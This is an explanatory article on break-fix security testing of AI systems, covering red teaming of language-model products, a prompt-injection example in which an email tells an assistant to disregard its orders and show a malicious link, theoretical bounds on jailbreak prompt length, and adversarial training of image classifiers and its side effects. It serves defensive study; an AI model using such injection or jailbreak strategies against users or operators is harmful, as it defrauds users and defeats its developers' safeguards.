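# The break-fix cycle in security testing of AI systems, and how mitigations can open new attack surfaces

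## What a break-fix cycle is and how a fix can create a weakness

A break-fix cycle is a way of securing an AI system in which testers working for its owner try to make it misbehave, developers change it so that those attempts fail, and the testers try again. Companies use the method on large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, and on the products they build around them. It comes from computer security, where its record is mixed. Many repairs stopped little more than the reported attack, and a few created new weaknesses. AI developers who use the method face the same problem.

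### One round, step by step

A scammer can attack an assistant that reads a user's email, summarises it and drafts replies by sending the user an email containing a hidden instruction. The instruction tells the assistant to disregard its earlier orders and show a malicious link. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack on nearly the same product. The scammer needs no password or direct access to the assistant. The attack works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the text of the email together, and often fails to tell them apart.

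Indirect prompt injection hijacks an AI agent (a model that can take actions) through instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of a software tool. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who types an input that gets the model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as a convincing letter for defrauding pensioners.

The owner begins a round by setting its scope. They decide which harms count, such as a malicious link in a summary or a private message sent to a stranger, then work back to the routes by which an attacker could cause them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this order because it ties the testing to what could happen in real use. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can act on it. For the assistant, these include every incoming email and attachment, whatever the user types, and the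 ordinary software underneath. If the developers let the assistant open web pages, they add every web page to the attack surface.

A red team, made up of people or programs, then attacks the system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to an 1812 Prussian war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy and blue ones for Prussia. The team looks for attack strategies, meaning the ways attacks work, as distinct from their wording. For example, an email posing as a notice from the IT department and one posing as a notice from the user's bank both use the strategy of impersonating a trusted authority, though they may have few words in common.

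The team records each attempt, its strategy and its result. A model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, so one try per attack is not enough. Teams usually summarize the results as the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. Even a low rate can be a serious risk if an attacker can try many times. If a malicious email has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, a scammer who sends a hundred of them has a 63% chance of at least one success.

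The developers then choose a mitigation, or fix, which is any change intended to stop an attack. They may retrain the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them (adversarial training). They may add a guard classifier, a separate model or component that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content or attacks. A permission rule could forbid the assistant to send anything until the user approves it. If the fault is in ordinary code, the developers patch it.

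Teams most easily fool themselves at the retest, because replaying the recorded attacks shows only that the developers stopped what they had already seen. A better retest adds held-out attacks, which the team kept out of training and uses only to test the repaired system, and adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence. It also runs ordinary email through the assistant to see what the fix has broken. Majumdar and colleagues write that the basic duties of the process include tracking findings, ranking them by risk, repairing them and checking that the fixes introduce no new problems. Without that loop, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". The team then works on whatever the retest found in another round.

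### Penetrate and patch

The United States Air Force ran something like this cycle in the early 1970s. Its "tiger teams" attacked military computers that were supposed to keep secret files from users without clearance. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who took part, described the results in *Computer Security* (1979), an article for military readers. The teams worked with the limited access of a legitimate user, and in every case he knew of, they found serious weaknesses within hours or days.

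One organisation that handled intelligence data put considerable effort into fixing the GCOS operating system, but the tiger team easily got round the fixes. Honeywell then produced a new computer for Multics, the system with the best security design the team had met, and corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported. The corrections introduced a new flaw, which the team used to break in again. On another machine, an installation had added programs to keep classified and unclassified jobs apart. The team turned those programs into a Trojan horse, a useful-looking program with a hidden harmful function, which secretly copied the classified jobs for later collection.

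Schell thought a fix was likely to have flaws of its own, because security holes mostly come from human oversight in a hard design problem and whoever writes the fix faces the same problem. New attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Testing everything was impossible, since trying all possible programs on a large computer would take longer than the sun will last. An attacker needs only one hole that the defender missed. Schell wanted the Air Force to stop relying on finding and fixing holes and instead build a "security kernel", a small set of programs through which every access to information must pass, simple enough to check against a mathematical model.

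He was arguing for a programme the Air Force had just cancelled and chose his cases to support it, but his verdict lasted. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) wrote that "penetrate and patch" had in most cases been a task without end, and that a fix sometimes introduced new flaws. They added that new or modified systems still needed testing despite better ways of building them, because programmers can reintroduce in the code a flaw that the designers had kept out of the specification.

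The best available figure for how often known flaws return as variants comes from Google's yearly counts of "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is public. *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days that came to light in 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws. For the first half of that year, Stone (2022) found that at least nine of 18 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. These counts include only attacks that somebody caught and disclosed, so the true share could be higher or lower.

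For one Windows flaw and one Chromium flaw, the vendors blocked the path the demonstration attack took but left the underlying error in place, and attackers reached it by another path. An Apple patch checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Developers fixed a bug in WebKit, the engine of Apple's browser, in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were using the bug in 2022. The WebKit case is a reason to keep replaying old attacks in every round of testing.

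*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of 2025, counts 90 zero-days but doesn't give the share that were variants, so it doesn't show whether patching has improved. Incomplete patches still occur. *A Shortcut to Coercion* (Dahan, 2026) describes a Microsoft patch of February 2026 for a flaw that the Russian hacking group APT28 had exploited. The patch stopped attackers from running their own code on the victim's machine, but they could still make the machine try to log in to a server of their choosing, without the victim clicking on anything.

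### Microsoft's Lesson 8

Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. In January 2025 they published eight lessons, the last of which is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They consider it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety, and argue that anyone with enough resources can break any system. The practical aim is therefore to make a successful attack cost more than it brings in, ideally much more. A scammer who expects $500 from a stolen password will not spend $5,000 to get it. They judged that most models were still cheap to jailbreak at the time, and they think this is why real attackers seldom use elaborate methods.

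The break-fix cycle is their way of making attacks harder. Testers attack the system and developers repair it, repeatedly, until it withstands many kinds of attack, as Microsoft had done with its Phi-3 language models. They hope prompt injection will become less of a threat, as the buffer overflow did. A buffer overflow is a software flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Engineers never eliminated these flaws, but layered defences and safer design made them much less dangerous.

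The comparison is fair but less encouraging than it seems. Charrier and colleagues report that memory corruption, the class of flaw that includes buffer overflows, still accounted for about 35% of the zero-days of 2025. Browsers, which their makers have hardened for years, accounted for less than 10% of the total, while business software and network equipment reached a record 48%. They take the browser figure as a sign that hardening works, with the caveat that attackers have become better at hiding. If browsers did become harder to attack, some attackers evidently found easier targets elsewhere, so hardening one target helps most when attackers have no easy alternative.

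Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn in Lesson 8 that "mitigations may also inadvertently introduce new risks", but they give no example, measurement or citation. Only one of their five case studies describes a repair. The owners of a video-processing application updated an outdated component and cut it off from the network, and the case study mentions no side effects. The lack of evidence may be due to the division of labour at Microsoft, where the red team looks for risks and the product teams develop the mitigations. The warning is plausible, and Schell would have recognised it at once, but as it stands it is an experienced team's opinion.

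They propose purple teaming, in which attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together and use each other's results. In an ordinary cycle, the red team might deliver a report on the email assistant and come back weeks later to test the repair. In a purple team, the attackers test a new filter while its developers are still writing it, and the developers see exactly how it fails.

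The evidence for this is also thin. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that purple teaming may raise the cost of attacks more than "a single round of red teaming" does. But a break-fix cycle already has several rounds, and they do not compare purple teaming with the cycle. The one work they cite for the claim, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues' *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), is a benchmark for how often language models write insecure code. It does not test whether attackers and defenders do better when they work side by side. Schell's experience is another reason for doubt, because if fresh attackers find what the previous team missed, a purple team whose members have grown used to one another may miss a good deal.

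### What can come of a fix

The warning is easier to test once "new risks" is defined. A fix is complete if the attack strategy no longer works in any wording and nothing else has become easier to attack. A team can observe only that its attackers tried and failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on who they were and how hard they tried. Schell thought the greater danger would come when people began to find "the tiger team could not get in" a convincing argument.

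A fix is too narrow if a variant of the attack still works. For example, the developers train the email assistant to ignore hidden text that claims to come from the IT department, so the scammer pretends to be the bank instead. Most of Stone's cases are of this type. The fix stops the attacks the developers tested it against and doesn't make the system weaker than before, though it does create false confidence.

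A displacing fix stops one attack but makes the system weaker against another. For example, the developers might train the assistant to put the user's wishes above everything else, so that no email can overrule them. This stops injections by email, but the assistant may become more willing to help a user with a fraudulent letter. The corrections to Multics are another example, since they introduced a new flaw.

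Finally, the fix itself may be open to attack. A guard classifier has to read the scammer's email to judge it, so he might look for phrasing that it passes as harmless, or plant phrasing that makes it block somebody else's legitimate invoices. Schell's Trojan horse, which the team built out of the separation programs, is an example of the same problem on a 1970s mainframe. One fix can have several of these faults at once.

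Which fault is likely depends on how the fix changes the system. A filter that can only block, placed in front of an unchanged model, can be too narrow or become a target itself. But it does not displace weaknesses in the strict sense, because it cannot make the model obey a malicious email that the model would have ignored before. Retraining can, because it adjusts the numbers inside the model that govern all of its behaviour, and the developers see the effect only on the inputs they test.

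Even a fix that stops every attack interferes with legitimate use. If the assistant discards all emails with links, the user will never receive a malicious link, but will also miss boarding passes and password resets. Refusing or blocking legitimate requests is called over-refusal. A low attack success rate means little without the over-refusal rate, since an assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

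Some arithmetic shows how the success rate can mislead even when everyone reports it honestly. Suppose the red team has recorded 100 successful attacks on the email assistant. Ninety use strategy A, hidden text in the body of the email, and ten use strategy B, instructions inside an attachment. The developers find a fix that stops A entirely and leaves B alone. When the team replays its 100 attacks, ten succeed:

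90 × 0 + 10 × 1 = 10

The measured success rate has fallen from 100% to 10%. A scammer who switches to attachments still succeeds every time.

The 10% is a fact about the red team's files. It averages over strategies according to how often the team happened to use each one, and had the files held fifty attacks of each kind, the same fix would have scored 50%. Attackers do not draw at random from those files. Against somebody who can choose, the relevant number is the success rate of the best strategy left, which was 100% before the fix and is 100% after it. (If attachments cost the scammer much more trouble than plain text, the fix has still raised the price, and that is what Lesson 8 asks of it.)

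The same average can hide displacement. If B had worked in only half of its ten cases at the start, there would have been 95 successes in 100. If the fix for A then had the side effect of making B work every time, the replay would again give ten successes. The overall rate would have dropped from 95% to 10%, even though B had become twice as effective. Separate rates for A and B would show this, but they would not reveal a strategy C that nobody on the team has thought of. For that, the team needs held-out attacks or new attackers.

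### Why nobody expects a last round

Bullwinkel and colleagues have a theoretical reason for calling the work endless. They state it like this: if a language model gives some output any probability above zero, there is a sufficiently long prompt that will elicit it. The theorem they cite is more conditional. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

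P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved source P₋ before anybody has typed a prompt. After good safety training it is tiny. A prompt changes the weights. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved source is evidence that the text comes from that source, and the model, whose job is to continue a text in keeping with its beginning, shifts towards it. Let β be the least evidence that such a sentence carries on average. Then there is a prompt of

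(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's behaviour, scored from −1 to +1, to within a margin ε of the ill-behaved source's level.

The logarithm is bad news for defenders. If α is about one in 66 million (so that log 1/α is 18), β is 6 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives fewer than four sentences. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would add little more than one sentence.

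The theorem assumes that the good and bad sources can be separated in this way and stay distinguishable however long the text becomes. It also assumes that the ill-behaved source stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt, that the model's weights are fixed, and that the attacker has room for a long enough prompt. If training removed a behaviour altogether, so that α was zero, the theorem would not apply. Wolf and colleagues got a Llama 2 chat model to change its behaviour after roughly the predicted number of sentences. However, nobody can extract the "ill-behaved source" from a real model, so they substituted a model retrained to behave badly. The behaviours were also mild, such as expressing anti-immigration views. The theorem covers only what a model writes, so it does not apply to a permission rule, in ordinary code, that keeps the email assistant from sending anything without the user's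 approval.

In the theory, fixes still make attacks harder, as Lesson 8 describes, by increasing the number of sentences an attack needs. A standing instruction to behave well, placed before every conversation, lengthens the required attack in proportion to the instruction's length. Sampling several answers and keeping the best-behaved one also lengthens it, but only logarithmically in the number of answers sampled.

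Wolf and colleagues found β to be five times larger in the chat model, which had been trained on human preferences, than in the raw model it started from. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. By their formula, training that tripled log 1/α and multiplied β by five would make the necessary prompt shorter. They leave the conjecture open, and two mild behaviours measured through stand-ins are weak evidence for it. If it is correct, the procedure developers use to make models safe would itself cause displacement.

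The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a broader argument on June 9, 2026. *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model* announces a proof by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. In the paper containing the proof, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) objects that Wolf and colleagues rely on strong assumptions that may fail in practice, and he wants to assume only that AI systems compute.

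His argument is modeled on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. Only finitely many programs are shorter than a given length n, and each outputs at most one prompt, so infinitely many forbidden prompts can't be produced by any program that short. If a checker could prove this about even one prompt, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find that prompt and output it. For large n, the searching program would itself be shorter than n, which is a contradiction. So there are truths about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify.

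The proof has a gap at the point most important for security. The unprovable truth concerns the length of the programs that generate a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without that information. A filter that rejects every input blocks every forbidden prompt, regardless of Gödel's result. Such a filter is useless, which suggests that the real limit is a trade-off between security and usefulness. Vassilev's theorem does not describe that trade-off. His more practical observation is harder to dispute. Real models accept inputs of finite length, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all with the resources on Earth. Schell said much the same about programs in 1979.

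Vassilev's advice holds despite the gap in his proof. He recommends that organisations keep red teams searching continuously, update the guardrails with every new attack they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through. NIST uses Microsoft's terms to describe the goal as the point at which finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford. But Vassilev observes that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, somebody usually soon uses it on another system that shares it. Those later attackers pay almost nothing for the discovery. The cost of attacking the email assistant may therefore depend less on how hard the weakness was to find than on how soon it is fixed after somebody finds it.

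## Image classifiers: protection against one attack that exposed another

Wolf and colleagues could only conjecture that safety training makes some attacks on language models easier. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories, are much easier to experiment on. Researchers can state exactly what an attacker may do, train the same network with and without a fix, and count the errors. From 2017 they tested their best fix this way. It worked, but it had drawbacks that the usual tests didn't measure.

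### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A picture of a dog with a faint pattern of noise added still looks like a dog to a person, but a classifier may label it a ship.

The most common definition of "slightly" limits the largest change to any single number in the picture, called the ℓ∞ norm of the change. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, stores each picture as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under a bound of 8, an attacker may change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and may change all the other values by up to 8 at the same time. The attacker may not change even one value from 120 to 140, although hardly anyone would notice that either.

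Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a contest between attacker and developer:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network. The attacker's change is δ, and S is the set of changes the rules allow, such as those that move no value by more than 8. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The inner "max" represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. E averages this worst-case loss over the pictures and labels the network is likely to receive. The outer "min" represents the developer, who chooses θ to make that average as small as possible. If a picture has a loss of 0.1 but some allowed change would raise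 it to 3, adversarial training tries to reduce the 3 rather than the 0.1 that ordinary training would try to reduce.

There are too many allowed changes to try them all, so the attacker uses the gradient, which shows how steeply the loss rises or falls as each value in the picture changes. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves any value outside the bound back within it, and repeats. The training program then adjusts θ so that the network classifies the altered picture correctly. This small break-fix cycle runs automatically many thousands of times.

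On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 45.8% of test pictures correctly under their strongest attack. An undefended network gets practically none right. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. On MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits, the defended network kept 89.3% accuracy under attack. The defense depended heavily on the attack used in training. When the researchers trained with a fast one-step attack and a large bound, the network learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

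### Defences that only hid the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient is missing or misleading. A defence can cause this by rounding the input, adding randomness, or passing the picture through a long chain of processing. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual attack can no longer find them. For some years, researchers repeatedly mistook this effect, called gradient masking, for security.

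Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference, ICLR 2018. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker who knows everything about the network, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, mostly by replacing the step that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over the defence's randomness. The other two defences, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it with much more modest claims, held up.

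Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, weakened the defence it was combined with. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30%, while Mądry and colleagues' network, which used adversarial training without the encoding, kept 47%. The attack that the inventors used in training worked poorly against the encoding, so the network was trained on weak adversarial examples. There was a sign of this in their own tests. Adversarial examples generated on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, but the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%, even though an attacker who knows more should do at least as well.

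By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence also tested it with adaptive attacks, as Google later did with its Gemini models. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the recent defences they took from three leading conferences, reducing most of them to the level of a baseline network. They used no new techniques. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Many defences that included adversarial training were also less robust than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had been, and the paper gives three of the thirteen as examples.

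Neither set of defences was a random sample. The 2020 team chose its defences to illustrate different ideas, but it chose them before knowing the results and reported every result. Even so, 20 of the 22 defences failed, which is a poor record for peer-reviewed work whose inventors had good reason to test carefully.

Tramèr and colleagues also argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. That claim now looks too strong. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* reported an AI agent that broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises and 9 of 51 taken from real research code. Models have improved greatly since then, so 9 of 51 is best read as a minimum. *AutoAdvExBench* still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons for false claims of robustness.

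Most of these defences did nothing, so they don't show that an effective fix can do harm. Adversarial training is a better test of that because it works.

### Resisting one kind of noise at the expense of another

Another way to limit an attacker is the ℓ1 rule, which caps the sum of all the changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used an ℓ∞ bound of 4 and an ℓ1 bound of 2,000 on CIFAR-10. Under the ℓ∞ rule, an attacker may shift all 3,072 values in an image by 4, which creates a faint haze but adds up to 12,288 and so breaks the ℓ1 rule. Under the ℓ1 rule, an attacker may change eight values by 250 each, which creates a few bright specks and breaks the ℓ∞ rule. A network that classifies hazy images correctly may still misclassify images with specks.

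Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no network can resist both the haze attack and the speck attack. In their example, a classifier has to decide whether the label is +1 or −1. It gets one strong clue, a number that usually equals the label, and many weak clues, each of which is noise shifted very slightly towards the label. If there are 10,000 weak clues, each shifted by 0.03 with a standard deviation of 1, together they give the right answer about 99.9% of the time. The haze attack moves every weak clue by 0.06 in the opposite direction, which reverses their shifts and barely affects the strong clue. The speck attack changes only the strong clue, from +1 to −1 or back.

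Suppose the strong clue points to +1 and the weak clues to −1. The input could be a +1 case after a haze attack or a −1 case after a speck attack. The two look the same, so any answer is right for one and wrong for the other. The classifier's accuracies against haze and specks therefore add up to at most 100%, and on average it does no better than a coin toss.

The proof is sound, but real pictures may contain features that survive both attacks, and Tramèr and Boneh say themselves that their example is much simpler than real data. So they also trained real networks. The table gives their MNIST results as the percentage of 1,000 test digits classified correctly under the strongest attack of each type. (ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, between the other two in character.)

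| Trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Attacker picks the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| ℓ1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, worst case | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

Training against ℓ∞ noise left the network about as weak against ℓ1 noise as it had been with no defence (12.1% accuracy against 12.4%, a difference well within chance). That fix was too narrow, but these figures don't quite support the claim for which people often cite this work, that protection against one attack increases vulnerability to another. The next fix did weaken an existing protection. When Tramèr and Boneh extended the training to all three kinds of noise, accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell from 91.1% to 71.7%. A developer who had started with ℓ∞ protection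 and then added protection against the other two kinds of noise would have lost a good part of the original protection.

The broader training was still the right repair. An attacker free to choose the method would have reduced the ℓ∞ network to 6.8% accuracy, but the broadly trained one only to 52.4%. On CIFAR-10, training against both kinds of noise lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by less, from 71.0% to 65.7%, and raised accuracy against the worse of the two attacks from 16.4% to 61.1%. Even training against ℓ1 noise alone raised ℓ∞ accuracy from zero to 53.4%. Real networks on real pictures therefore showed a trade-off, but a much milder one than the complete conflict in the proof.

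Part of the MNIST loss had another cause, gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues had found that their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network also resisted ℓ2 noise well. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design, and it seemed to do the same, keeping 78.1% accuracy under PGD. An attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients, cut that to 14.0%. The network had learned to disregard brightness below about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of an MNIST picture is black, so the gradient was zero at most pixels and PGD could not use it to find which ones to brighten. This masking was an unintended result of training, and it also appeared in the network trained against all three kinds of noise.

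Attackers can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against ℓ∞ noise and against small rotations and shifts of the picture, but never against both at once. They then attacked the networks with weaker versions of both at the same time. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

Later methods give better protection against several kinds of noise and need less computation. Training on every kind of noise for every picture multiplies the computation required, and *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) avoids this by covering the different kinds over the course of training instead of all at once. By the time of *Generalist++* (October 2025), there were at least four earlier methods for several kinds of noise to compare against. *S2O* (March 2026) adds a constraint on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing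 method, and reports the best accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who may choose among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, at two settings of the bounds. This is progress, but it does not show that one network now matches three networks each trained against a single kind of noise.

The order of repairs may matter too. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from a CIFAR-10 network already trained against ℓ∞-bounded noise and measured how training against each of 21 attacks affected resistance to the others. Training against bounded noise helped with most "semantic" attacks, which alter properties of a picture that a person could name, but training against most semantic attacks damaged resistance to bounded noise. A team that fixed the faults in the wrong order could therefore undo its own work. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution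 Robustness* (2026) examines a related trade-off, between resisting adversarial noise and coping with data in which a misleading correlation no longer holds. Its theoretical analysis finds that the conflict can appear or vanish depending on how easily the features in the data separate the categories, so developers still have to measure it on their own data.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer to every altered version of an image within the bound. This is correct only if all those versions belong to the same category. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when about 20 pixels change. A network trained to ignore changes of that size will still classify it as a 3.

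An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not the true label, because the network is too sensitive. Here the network is too insensitive, or "invariant", so it gives the same answer even when the true label has changed. A forger might use the first kind to make a machine misread the amount on a cheque that looks unaltered. With the second kind, the forger changes the amount that people see, but the machine still reads the old one.

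To produce such pictures, Tramèr and colleagues searched for the most similar image of a different digit for each of 100 test digits, and copied parts of the difference into the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ bound of 0.4, the automatic alterations succeeded for 37% of the digits and the handmade ones for 88%.

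An undefended network agreed with the human readers on 51% of the successful automatic alterations at that bound. A network trained against ℓ∞ noise of up to 0.3 agreed on 16%, and another robust design on only 8%. When the rule limited the number of changed pixels instead, the undefended network agreed in 80% of cases and the robust ones in 27% to 58%. Each percentage rests on a few dozen pictures, so the exact figures are uncertain, but there is little doubt that all the robust networks did worse than the undefended one. Here the fix did move the weakness, since the defended networks made mistakes that the undefended one avoided.

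One network came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly, whatever changes an attacker made within a bound of 0.4. The proof was valid, but it counted the original label as correct even when a person would now read the altered image as a different digit. On all 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the human readers 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

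A bound of 0.4 is arguably far too large. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. The guarantee should therefore have been stated for a smaller bound. But the large bound doesn't explain the whole finding, because even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 did worse on these altered digits than the undefended network. The problem grew steadily with the bound used in training.

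Part of this is provable, almost by definition. If the bound is larger than the distance to the nearest picture with a different true label, a network that never changes its answer within the bound must get that picture wrong. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that building a distance measure that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task, so nobody can expect to choose a perfect bound in advance. They showed experimentally, on MNIST, that adversarial training does harm even with small bounds. They chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and they expected the same problem on photographs once networks that classify them became robust enough.

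MNIST also helps explain why ordinary tests missed the problem, because its digits are clean, centred and upright. The number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this collection and remains so under noise of 0.4, though it is a poor guide to whether a person would read an 8. A network can rely on such signs and still score well. When Tramèr and colleagues added small random rotations and shifts to the training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large bounds still did worse than an undefended network.

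*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (June 2025) generated pictures that differ from one another but that a network treats as equivalent, and asked people to classify them. People recognised the pictures made for an adversarially trained network well and those made for a standard network rather poorly. In general, then, adversarial training seems to bring what a network ignores closer to what people ignore, rather than simply making the network ignore more. This is compatible with the 2020 result, which concerns small changes chosen to cross the line between two categories. A network can have more human-like vision overall and still misjudge a small change like the stroke that turns a 3 into a 5.

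### Revealing who was in the training data

The side effects described so far are all wrong answers. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) looked for a privacy risk that accuracy tests would not detect. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a person's record tries to determine whether the developers trained the model on it. If they trained it only on one hospital's patient records, a correct guess that the record was used reveals that the person was a patient there.

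Adversarial training makes it easier to tell which pictures a network was trained on, because it keeps the network's answers steady around each training picture but works less well around new ones. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 96% of its training pictures correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. An attacker can exploit this gap by perturbing a picture and checking whether the network stays confident. If it does, the picture was probably in the training set.

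Song and colleagues tested six defences, three of which came with mathematical guarantees. They gave the attacker equal numbers of training pictures and new ones, so that blind guessing would be right half the time. On CIFAR-10, guesses about an undefended network were right 57.4% of the time, and guesses about the adversarially trained one 75.7%. Measured as twice the margin over guessing, the attacker's advantage rose from 14.9% to 51.3%, or about three and a half times. The largest increase, four and a half times, came from one of the guaranteed defences on a small set of face photographs. (They set the attacker's thresholds to the best possible values, so these are worst-case figures.)

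There is good evidence that the training itself caused the leak, because leakage grew as the training got stronger. The attacker was right 66.5% of the time with a bound of 2, 72.4% with a bound of 4, and 75.7% with a bound of 8. Leakage also rose when the training used adversarial versions of a larger share of the pictures. Retraining the networks without particular pictures changed the robust network's answers on those pictures more than the undefended network's, so each training picture had more influence on the robust network.

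The results on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, were exceptions. Attackers did worse against the three guaranteed defences (between 50.6% and 52.7% at best) than against the undefended network (57.1%). The defended networks had not learned their training pictures well, with accuracy on them below 90%, so they leaked little information about them. Song and colleagues' results don't support the broader statement in a February 2026 survey, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, that the loss of privacy is a general trade-off that holds for guaranteed defences too.

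Song and colleagues also found a partial remedy. It adds a term to the training objective that pushes the network to process altered and unaltered pictures alike, which helps its robustness carry over to new pictures. On Fashion-MNIST, the attacker's success fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, lower than for the undefended network, and accuracy under attack rose from 68.1% to 78.7%. Privacy and robustness both improved, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about four points. The remedy was weaker on the face photographs, where the attacker's success fell from 68.8% to 63.1%. The attacker's advantage there was still more than twice its advantage against the undefended network. They had no proof that robustness must reduce privacy and left the question open.

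Attackers can also copy a model by querying it, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) cites work by Khaled and colleagues in which such attackers often did better against adversarially trained models. It also cites studies in which training methods designed for privacy made models easier to fool, and a later analysis showing that such models can be robust. The paper itself argues that training data stays private when a model relies on fragile features, which small amounts of noise can override and adversarial training is designed to remove.

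Smith, Torp and Breuer published the most worrying version in October 2026, in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They studied attacks that reconstruct training images, here photographs of faces, from a trained network. Simple adaptive changes to the standard attack raised the measured leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, and the increase was largest for the defences with the best reported privacy. Robustness defences had the same problem in 2018. With the corrected measurements, leakage closely tracked adversarial robustness across recent privacy defences and ordinary training methods.

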